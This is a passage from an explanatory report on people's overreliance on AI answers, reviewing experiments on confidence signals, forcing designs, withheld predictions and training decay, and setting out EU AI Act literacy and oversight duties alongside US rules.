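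None of the aids significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all LSAT conditions combined, people also gained more confidence when they wrongly relied on GPT-4o or on themselves than when they chose correctly between the two. Feeling more confident after using a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that the answer is right.

### What happens when a confidence signal is wrong?

A confidence signal is useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. The highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had a weaker basis, which was the probability GPT-4o had given each word. It marked words below about 61% and used a stronger colour below about 37%. A low probability can mean that the model hasn't learned a fact, but it can also mean that several words would have fitted equally well. A false figure, such as last year's tax threshold, can have a high probability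 if it appeared many times in the training data.

The fact-checking experiment shows that confidence scores can influence people even when they contain no information about which verdicts are right. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that the AI's confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its unsure ones. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. With only eight claims, some of that 16-percentage-point difference may reflect the particular claims, but the direction is what one would expect if people take a percentage at face value.

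An employer could also use other AI models to rate each answer and show the clerk a red or green light. Suppose a payroll chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a clerk without the lights catches 4 of the 10. The light is red for 7 of the wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. If the clerk carefully checks every red answer and accepts every green one, 3 errors get through instead of 6. The clerk makes 16 checks to find 7 errors, or about 2.3 checks per error, compared with 10 per error if the clerk checked all 100 answers.

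The same lights do harm if the checking models share the chatbot's blind spots. They may all have learned the old tax thresholds, for instance. If red appears for only 2 of the 10 wrong answers, 8 errors get through, which is worse than having no lights at all. For a clerk who trusts the lights completely,

errors accepted = wrong answers × (1 − share of wrong answers that get a red light)

The signal therefore has to flag more than 40% of errors, the share this clerk would have caught alone. An experienced clerk who catches 80% needs a much better signal than a new recruit who catches 10%. Staff who keep checking some of the answers marked green will miss fewer errors when the signal is wrong, but they will save less time.

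Before showing warning lights to anyone, an employer can test them on answers already known to be right or wrong and measure the share of errors they flag. The test has to include the kinds of error that matter most in the office, because lights that catch invented sources may still miss outdated figures.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Some designs put the aid before the AI's answer instead of after it. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, automatic decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 Americans online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

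The researchers compared three designs with two ordinary displays, which showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first design, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. One of the ordinary displays also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

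| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong suggestion accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people using these designs still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Presumably, many either had no firm view of their own before they saw the AI's suggestion or gave that view up afterward.

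Overall accuracy was the same with the forcing designs as with the ordinary displays, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing designs. The AI was right 75% of the time, and at that rate the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

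The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first is better than waiting. The LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues is another reason for caution, because everyone in it answered first, and participants with no additional aid still accepted 56% of the wrong advice they disagreed with.

Forcing people to think also has drawbacks that don't show up in a 15-minute online task. A clerk who waits 30 seconds for each of 60 answers a day loses half an hour. Answering first can remove most of the benefit of using AI, because a clerk who has already drafted a letter has little need for the chatbot's version. Answering first makes more sense for judgments that a person can make quickly and where a mistake is serious, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit.

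Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across designs, people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. An employer that chooses the display its staff say they prefer may therefore end up with more overreliance.

People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more from these designs. When the AI was wrong, their rate of completely correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) rose from 2% to 11%. For others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. On the easier measure of picking the right ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally. It is therefore uncertain whether these designs would widen the gap between the two groups in an office.

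### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

A system could avoid misleading people by withholding its answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. In a task similar to the one in the JAMA trial, clinicians decided which treatments to give patients who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

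All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other clinicians, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was leaving the decision to them. The figures below cover only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
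|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (of patients without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (of patients with the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI. Clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they had without AI, and about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Accuracy with predictions withheld was an estimated 7 points lower than without AI, but the margin of error was wide and the difference was not significant.

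Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Everyone in this group had confirmed in writing that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against a condition, so a one-line instruction was not enough to prevent the effect. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more training might help.

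The 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher for the others. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were more likely to be older and physicians.

The withholding was also nearly perfect, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A system in real use would have to estimate its own reliability without the correct diagnoses, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

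The same misunderstanding could happen in an office. If an AI payroll assistant lists an employee's tax and pension deductions but leaves out a doubtful student-loan deduction, a clerk may assume there isn't one. A form that requires the clerk to enter a figure, or to confirm that none applies, would make the omission harder to overlook.

### Could these aids replace training?

None of these experiments compared an aid with a training course. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors. That research examined doctors' own reasoning, not how they respond to wrong AI output. The trial mentioned earlier, of on-screen signals for physicians trained in AI, can test only whether adding signals improves on training alone.

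Several of the aids also depend on knowledge that staff may not have. A clerk needs to know that a missing prediction is not a "no", that a highlighted word is not necessarily false, and that a green light comes from another system that can be wrong. A short lesson can cover these facts, which are more specific than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes. It is uncertain whether the lesson would change decisions, since the clinicians who confirmed that a missing prediction meant nothing still missed more treatments.

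## How long do the effects last?

Nobody yet knows how long AI literacy training keeps people from accepting wrong answers. Most trials tested people straight after the lesson, and the longest gap in the main trials was two days. Research on similar training suggests that effects shrink within weeks or months, and that reminders may restore some of them. Much of that research concerns phishing, or fraudulent emails that try to get people to click a link or reveal a password. In the largest phishing trials, training barely changed what staff did at work, even while the training program was still running.

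### How long did the trials wait?

| Trial | Teaching | Gap before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, Estonian students | Four-minute text | None |
| Ayre and colleagues, Australian adults | Short animation or images | None |
| Orchinik and Rand, American adults | One-paragraph warning | None |
| Candelon and colleagues, BCG consultants | 30 minutes of training | None |
| Kamali and colleagues, intelligence analysts | Half-hour talk | None |
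| Hayden and colleagues, medical students | Lecture | None |
| Clerc and colleagues, French pupils | Two-hour workshop | Two days |

The table omits the trials of physicians in Pakistan because they had no untrained group, so they could not measure the effect of training or whether it faded.

We found no trial in which researchers taught people about AI and then measured, weeks or months later, how many wrong AI answers they accepted. One may exist, but *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* still calls for such a test. It notes that the effects of lessons against misinformation weaken after about 13 days without reinforcement.

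### Why might an effect fade?

A payroll clerk who takes a course in January could be accepting a chatbot's wrong answers again by June. The clerk may have forgotten the lesson, or may remember it but have stopped checking because the chatbot is nearly always right. The chatbot may also have changed, so that the lesson no longer applies.

It is easy to stop checking when errors are rare. If a share e of answers is wrong and the errors are scattered at random, the average number of right answers between two errors is

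(1 − e) ÷ e

For a clerk who gets 10 answers a day, five days a week, the difference between a 10% and a 1% error rate looks like this:

| | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers between errors, on average | 9 | 99 |
| Chance of a whole week without an error | 0.5% | 61% |
| Answers that seem right between noticed errors, if the clerk notices 40% of errors | 24 | 249 |

The last row is the most relevant, because the clerk takes a missed error for a right answer. With the better chatbot, the clerk would notice a mistake about once every five weeks.

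Trattner (October 2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula for how such experience changes a person's view of an AI system:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) ÷ (k + answers seen)

Here k is the weight the person gives the original statement, measured in answers. Suppose the course taught the clerk that the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the clerk gives this as much weight as 20 answers, so k is 20. After 80 answers in a row that seem right, perceived reliability is (18 + 80) ÷ 100, or 98%. The clerk still remembers the figure from the course but now gives more weight to experience.

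In Trattner's model, people check a system less as they come to see it as more reliable. This theoretical model has been simulated but not yet tested on people, though it draws on earlier research in which people monitored automated aids less once the aids had proved reliable. Checking less can be sensible if the system is as reliable as people think, but those who miss most of its errors may overestimate its reliability.

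An employer could make errors more frequent by planting some. If a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, planting one error for every 50 real answers would cut the average run of right answers from 99 to about 33. If the clerk missed a planted error, someone would have to remove it before it reached a payslip.

Employers have to rewrite outdated lessons rather than repeat them, because different models fail in different ways. For example, a course might teach a clerk to check the chatbot's tax thresholds. If the supplier then fixes the thresholds but the new version sometimes leaves out a pension deduction, a clerk who remembers the course perfectly will keep checking the thresholds instead of the deduction. Reminding the clerk of the old lesson would make this worse.

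An announced test and a test with errors planted in normal work could together help an employer tell whether workers have forgotten the training or stopped applying it. A clerk who catches errors in the announced test but misses the planted ones probably remembers the lesson but has stopped checking. If the clerk misses errors in both, they may have forgotten the lesson or never learned it.

### How quickly do people forget?

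The most detailed evidence on forgetting comes from studies of "inoculation" against misinformation, in which people see weakened examples of misleading material and learn what is wrong with them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. The experiments tested a text about false claims that scientists disagree on climate change, a game in which players spread misinformation themselves, and a short video about manipulative emotional language. After about nine days, some participants also received a booster, such as a repeat of the lesson.

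The table gives the difference between people who had the lesson and those who did not, in standard deviations.

| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the game lost about half or more of their effect in little over a week. The video had a smaller effect at first but kept more of it. (The paper's discussion section says that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, which contradicts both its abstract and the result at 29 days.)

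Memory of the lesson predicted the lasting effect better than motivation to resist misinformation did. The results for the video boosters are consistent with this. The effect was 0.44 after a booster that explained again how emotional manipulation works, but 0.26 after one that only warned about the threat of misinformation, hardly more than with no booster at all. A reminder for office staff might therefore work better if it showed them what the chatbot's errors look like than if it repeated that chatbots make mistakes.

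Being tested may also help people remember. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a misinformation game disappeared within two months, but lasted for three months when researchers tested people repeatedly. If this applies to AI errors, regular seeded-error tests would both measure workers' ability to catch errors and help them retain it.

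The effects of some teaching last much longer. Trattner cites school lessons and a podcast on how to assess claims about medical treatments, both of which still helped people a year later.

### A phishing tutorial for office staff

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) followed staff at a German state office for land surveying for a year. The employees, most of whom had a background in surveying or a related field, attended a compulsory three- to four-hour tutorial on computer security. Different groups of volunteers then took the same test at different times, sorting 20 email screenshots into phishing and legitimate.

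The average d′, a measure of the ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails, was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 immediately after it and 1.60 four months later, so about half of the gain had gone by then. After six and eight months, staff were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. However, those groups had only 37 and 54 people, which may have been too few to detect a remaining benefit.

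The initial gain was real discrimination, because staff did not become significantly readier to call emails phishing in general.

After six months, other groups received a reminder. Staff who had just seen an eight-minute text, a video or interactive examples did significantly better than staff before the tutorial, but those who had seen a three-minute text did not. Six months after the reminder, average d′ was still between 1.77 and 1.96 in the groups with the three longer reminders, although each of these groups had at most 17 people. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the video and the interactive examples still worked. They contradict themselves on the longer text, reporting a significant result in one part of the paper but not in another. The significant results all compare reminded staff with staff before the tutorial, so they don't establish that a reminder was better than none.

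Staff taking this test knew they were looking for phishing, so it measured what they could still do when paying attention, not what they would do while working through a full inbox.

### What changes in everyday work?

Simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails, is the closest thing to planting errors in everyday work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system, including doctors, nurses, and finance and human resources staff. The hospital system sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months and randomly assigned staff to groups. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

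On average, the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more with the wording of the email, from 1.8% for a message about a password to 30.8% for one about holiday rules. Staff also paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of all sessions.

Employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for more than a year. A simpler explanation than a lesson that lasted all year is that the course had little effect to begin with, though either may be true. The timing of the course was not random, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison of training pages.

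Other large studies are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues report that *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months and found that staff who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. They also describe a later study in which training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing again. Perhaps the reminder had more effect than the lesson. Employees interviewed for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) also said they found regular reminders most useful.

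Falling for a fake email may make people less careful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. But the paper estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, possibly because nothing bad happened after the first click. The increase largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious emails. These estimates depend on statistical adjustment, because employees were not randomly assigned to click.

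*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of continuous training at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. The whole workforce took part, so there seems to have been no untrained group for comparison. Since click rates depend so much on the email, using emails that were easier to spot later in the year could produce a similar fall.

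### How well do these comparisons fit AI?

Catching AI errors may be harder to teach than spotting scam emails. An employee can usually ignore a suspicious email without much consequence, and many scam emails contain a visible clue, such as a misspelt web address. But a payroll clerk who asks a chatbot for a tax threshold needs the answer, and last year's threshold looks just like this year's. However, the clerk uses the chatbot every day, and so has far more opportunities to practise than someone who receives one fake email a month.

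Most of the workplace studies also counted only the fake emails that people fell for, so they can't show whether trained staff started ignoring legitimate emails.

### A month with an accurate chatbot

Workers have to keep up their own skill at the job to catch AI errors, and using AI every day may leave them less practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab, is relevant, although it did not test people on AI errors. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four, 67 British and American adults judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

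The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of that drop was on fake items.

This looks like a loss of skill, but the judgments people made before using the chatbot in each session measure lasting skill better. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The larger fall may come from tiredness or from having relied on the chatbot minutes earlier, and the researchers mention both possibilities. They also acknowledge that no group did the same task without AI, so they can't rule out that people would have got worse anyway.

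The study gives better evidence that people didn't learn. Three sessions with a chatbot that explained its reasons left participants no better at judging news on their own. Even so, over the month, 18 of the 67 participants became more confident that the chatbot was teaching them. Employers shouldn't assume that staff will learn to check AI output just by working with it.

How a chatbot helps people may affect whether they keep their skills. Trattner describes an experiment in which school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Trattner's theory predicts that people will keep their skill if the task makes them check the evidence themselves, however reliable the AI is. The payroll clerk, for example, could work out a few payslips a week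 from the tax tables before seeing the chatbot's figures. This would also show the employer whether the clerk's skill was slipping.

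## What does the law require employers to teach?

In the European Union, organisations must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use AI, but the law sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test. Stricter rules will apply from December 2027 to people who oversee AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment. The United States has a voluntary national framework and some laws that require training for public employees. None of these rules requires employers to show that staff accept fewer wrong AI answers.

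### The duty before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required organisations to act on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them professionally under their own authority. A payroll office that uses a chatbot is a deployer. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the duty covers chatbots and organisations of every size and sector. The duty also covers contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf.

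Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the original Article 4 on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text.

| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
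| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| What organisations must consider | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected | The same |
| Duties of the European Commission and member states | None in Article 4 | Support organisations; the Commission must also publish practical examples |
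| Duties of the AI Board | None in Article 4 | Adopt recommendations |

The change for employers is smaller than it may look. The original duty already required only an organisation's best efforts, and the European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *AI Literacy*, stated that employers did not have to measure what staff knew or obtain certificates.

The law no longer sets a standard for judging the result of training. Suppose a payroll office shows all its staff the same one-hour video. Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether a particular clerk had sufficient AI literacy for the job. An inspector can presumably still ask whether the video suited the clerk's knowledge and work, since organisations must still take these into account. But the office has not broken the law merely because one clerk learned too little. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) interprets the law similarly, advising organisations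 to document their training without certifying each person's competence.

The amendment did not change the Act's definition of AI literacy, which covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition doesn't mention checking output, but could easily include it.

### What should the training cover?

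The Commission's questions and answers set out a minimum for complying with the original Article 4. Organisations should make sure staff have a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and their opportunities and dangers. They should consider whether they develop AI or only use it, and what staff need to know about the risks of their systems. They should then adapt the training to what staff already know and what they use AI for.

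One question is about a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The European Commission replies that the duty applies and that the company should inform these employees about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce made-up information.

A short lesson that chatbots invent facts would seem to meet that expectation. But the Estonian students who read such a lesson rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers, with no clear drop in the number of wrong answers they accepted. An employer could therefore comply with the law by giving a lesson that makes its staff's decisions worse.

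The advice to consider the risks of particular systems is more promising. An employer that follows it closely might find that its chatbot often gives last year's tax thresholds, and teach staff about that error. But a list of general risks in the supplier's manual might also satisfy the advice. The Commission adds that asking staff to read a system's instructions may be ineffective and insufficient in many cases.

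The Bundesnetzagentur's guide, which covers the amended Article 4, also leaves the content to employers and presents its suggestions as optional. It suggests starting with the basics of AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their risks, and then training people for their particular roles. It recommends refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

### Why did lawmakers soften the duty?

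The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to help simplify the EU's digital rules. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have removed the duty that Article 4 places on organisations and had the Commission and member states encourage them to train their staff instead.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept a duty on organisations but made it less demanding. They signed the final text on 8 July 2026.

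The introductory notes to the signed text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explain the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy did not suit every organisation, and data indicated that the duty created extra compliance work, particularly for smaller businesses. The notes don't describe these data or discuss whether training under the old duty had prevented any mistakes.

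Businesses also had a practical reason to want the change, because it is hard to tell whether one person has reached a required level. Suppose the law required each worker to catch at least 8 of 10 seeded errors. A worker who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about one time in three, and one who catches only 60% would pass about one time in six. A longer test would be more reliable, but it would take more working time, and an employer would have to repeat it for every worker and every important system.

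This argument justifies removing the guaranteed level of AI literacy for each individual, but not the whole duty. The European Parliament and Council argue that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. Many employers have their own good reasons to train staff, since they pay for mistakes in their own accounts. But some mistakes mainly harm other people. If a benefits caseworker passes on a chatbot's wrong answer about eligibility, the family that loses its food benefits suffers more than the office does. An employer that considers only its own losses will do too little to prevent such errors.

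A binding duty also benefits workers. A clerk blamed by a manager for passing on a chatbot's mistake has a stronger reply if the employer was legally required to support their training and did nothing. That reply would have been weaker under the Commission's proposal.

Training bodies had their own reasons to prefer a legal duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep Article 4 and called the change a pragmatic recalibration. AI Campus is a German learning platform that offers free courses on AI and the AI Act, so a legal duty gives employers a reason to use them.

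The evidence on training doesn't clearly favour either side, because trials have not established that general AI courses reliably reduce overreliance. If they did, a weaker duty would probably lead workers to accept more AI errors. As it is, nobody can say how many errors the old wording prevented or how many more the new wording will allow.

### Have the examples and recommendations appeared?

The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance on the Act's official information website. The law sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any under this duty. The Bundesnetzagentur's guide, which quotes the new duty, lists the Commission's older webinar, questions and answers, and collection of practices, but no new examples.

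The older collection contains more than 40 AI literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies. Copying one of them does not automatically count as compliance, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability, but it does not evaluate or endorse the programs. Employers can therefore use the collection to see what others teach, but not whether it works.

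The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations, including common objectives, to help the Commission and national governments promote AI literacy. The recommendations will be addressed to those bodies, so they won't directly add to employers' duties. The Board must take European competence frameworks into account. The amendment's introductory notes mention two that governments could use, one on citizens' digital skills and one on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, but neither was written for a particular job such as payroll.

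The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that member states presented their work on AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. It does not mention any recommendations on literacy. The next meeting should take place in early March 2027.

The Council of the EU approved conclusions on AI skills around the same time, but these are a separate political statement and do not create duties for employers. According to the Council's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), the conclusions highlight the need for people of all ages to be able to engage critically and responsibly with AI.

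### Who enforces Article 4, and can it lead to a fine?

Each member state's market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems, enforce Article 4 against ordinary employers. They gained this role on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the duty began to apply.

Whether they can impose a fine depends on national law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the Act's original rules on fines, which set three maximum levels:

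- **€35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover** for prohibited uses of AI.
- **€15 million or 3%** for breaches of certain listed duties, including those of deployers under Article 26.
- **€7.5 million or 1%** for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

Fines are capped at the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized businesses. Article 4 is not on any of these lists. Cabral (2025), in a legal analysis of the original Act, therefore concluded that the Act alone sets no fine for breaching Article 4. The 2026 amendment added an item to the €15 million list, but that item concerns cooperation between companies that supply AI systems.

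However, the Act requires member states to set their own penalties. The original text mentioned warnings and non-monetary measures as possible penalties. The amended text adds administrative fines and applies to "any infringement" of the Act. The amendment softened the literacy duty, but it also made it clearer that national law can impose fines for breaching that duty.

Member states had to adopt their penalty rules by 2 August 2025, but some were late. The Dutch government opened a public consultation on its bill only in April 2026, according to SAIG, a commercial website about AI compliance. Employers therefore have to check the current law in their own country.

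The rules are different for some AI developers. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now supervises companies that provide both a general-purpose AI model and a system built on it, such as a chatbot. It also supervises providers of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The amended Act allows the Office to fine these companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for infringing any applicable provision, even one missing from the list. On that wording, such a developer could be fined under the Act for neglecting its own staff's AI literacy. An employer that only uses the developer's chatbot remains under national supervision.

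Commercial websites often give a simpler answer, and they contradict one another. SAIG puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 4 at €15 million or 3% of turnover, reasoning that Article 4 is a duty of deployers. But the list of duties in Article 99 covers deployers' duties under Article 26, not all their duties. Annexa, another vendor, gives €7.5 million or 1.5%, which matches no level of fine in Article 99.

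The Commission says in its questions and answers that penalties may be more likely if there is proof that an incident resulted from a lack of appropriate training. The AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, but they may be able to sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it causes harm, and recommends keeping good records of training.

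### Stricter rules for overseers of high-risk systems

The AI Act deals with overreliance more directly in its rules for high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding whether someone can get a loan. A chatbot that answers a payroll clerk's questions about tax thresholds would not normally be high-risk, but a recruiter in the same company might use a system that is.

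The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

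The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

| | Article 4 | Article 14 | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems |
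| What they must do | Support the development of AI literacy | Enable overseers to understand the system, stay aware of automation bias and override the output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Must people reach a certain level? | No | No level set | Yes, the "necessary" competence |
| Maximum fine set by the AI Act | None for ordinary employers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

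Article 26 is therefore more demanding than Article 4. A company that uses software to sort job applications can't meet it just by offering the recruiter a course, because the recruiter must be competent to oversee the software. The recruiter also needs "authority", because someone who spots a mistake but isn't allowed to overrule the software can't correct it. The article doesn't define "support", but it could include enough time to check.

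The Act doesn't specify how to establish that an overseer is competent. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could make this clearer.

The rule on automation bias requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but not to show that overseers resist it. Awareness doesn't always change behaviour, as with the clinicians who misread withheld predictions despite a written warning.

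A journal article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how difficult the awareness requirement would be to enforce. The employer largely controls the context. For example, a recruitment software company can add a warning about automation bias, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter has to review in a day.

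### When do the stricter rules begin?

Articles 14 and 26 have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment software. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

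High-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the relevant date will be subject to the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that buys recruitment software in 2026 and keeps using the same design may have no duty under Article 26 to choose a trained overseer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

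Until then, Article 4 still applies to people who oversee these systems, and keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not exempt an employer from it. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a legal commentary on the Commission's guidance, notes that AI literacy matters more for these people because they need to understand a system to oversee it properly. But since July 2026, Article 4 has required employers only to support the development of that understanding. Until December 2027, no provision of the AI Act requires a recruiter who oversees application-sorting software to reach a particular level of competence.

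### Rules in the United States

The AI literacy framework that the US Department of Labor published in February 2026 is voluntary. It describes what training could cover, and private employers face no penalty for ignoring it. Applied to the payroll clerk, its five content areas could look like this:

| Content area | What a payroll clerk might learn |
|---|---|
| Understanding AI principles | Why a chatbot can state a wrong figure fluently |
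| Exploring uses | Which payroll tasks suit a chatbot |
| Directing AI effectively | How to ask for a threshold by year and type of tax |
| Evaluating outputs | How to compare the figure with the official tax table |
| Using AI responsibly | Which employee data to keep out of the chatbot |

The framework is more explicit than Article 4 about checking output, because evaluation is one of its five areas. But a course can cover all five and spend only a few minutes on evaluation.

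Some public employers do have binding duties. Texas House Bill 3512, which became law in 2025, requires state and local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties to complete a certified AI training program every year. At the federal level, the AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide AI training for staff involved in government purchasing. The office must measure how many of them take part and collect their feedback.

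These laws are stricter than Article 4 about requiring training. The Texas law specifies who must take a course and how often, while an EU employer can choose other measures, such as written guidance or workshops. But the results for BCG's trained consultants suggest that participation and feedback are poor measures of reliance.

### Does compliance show that overreliance has fallen?

An employer can comply with Article 4 without collecting the evidence needed to tell whether its training affected anyone's decisions.

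| Evidence an employer might collect | Does Article 4 require it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Record of who attended | No, but the German regulator recommends it | That people took the course |
| Scores on a quiz about AI | No | What people know |
| Acceptance of right and wrong AI answers, before and after | No | Whether reliance changed |
| The same figures for similar staff without the course | No | Whether the course probably caused the change |

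Lawmakers have good reasons not to require a behavioural test. A small business may have too few employees to get a clear result, and a standard test would not match the errors of every AI system. A badly designed rule could also do harm. For example, if it counted only the wrong AI answers that employees caught, it would reward them for distrusting every answer.

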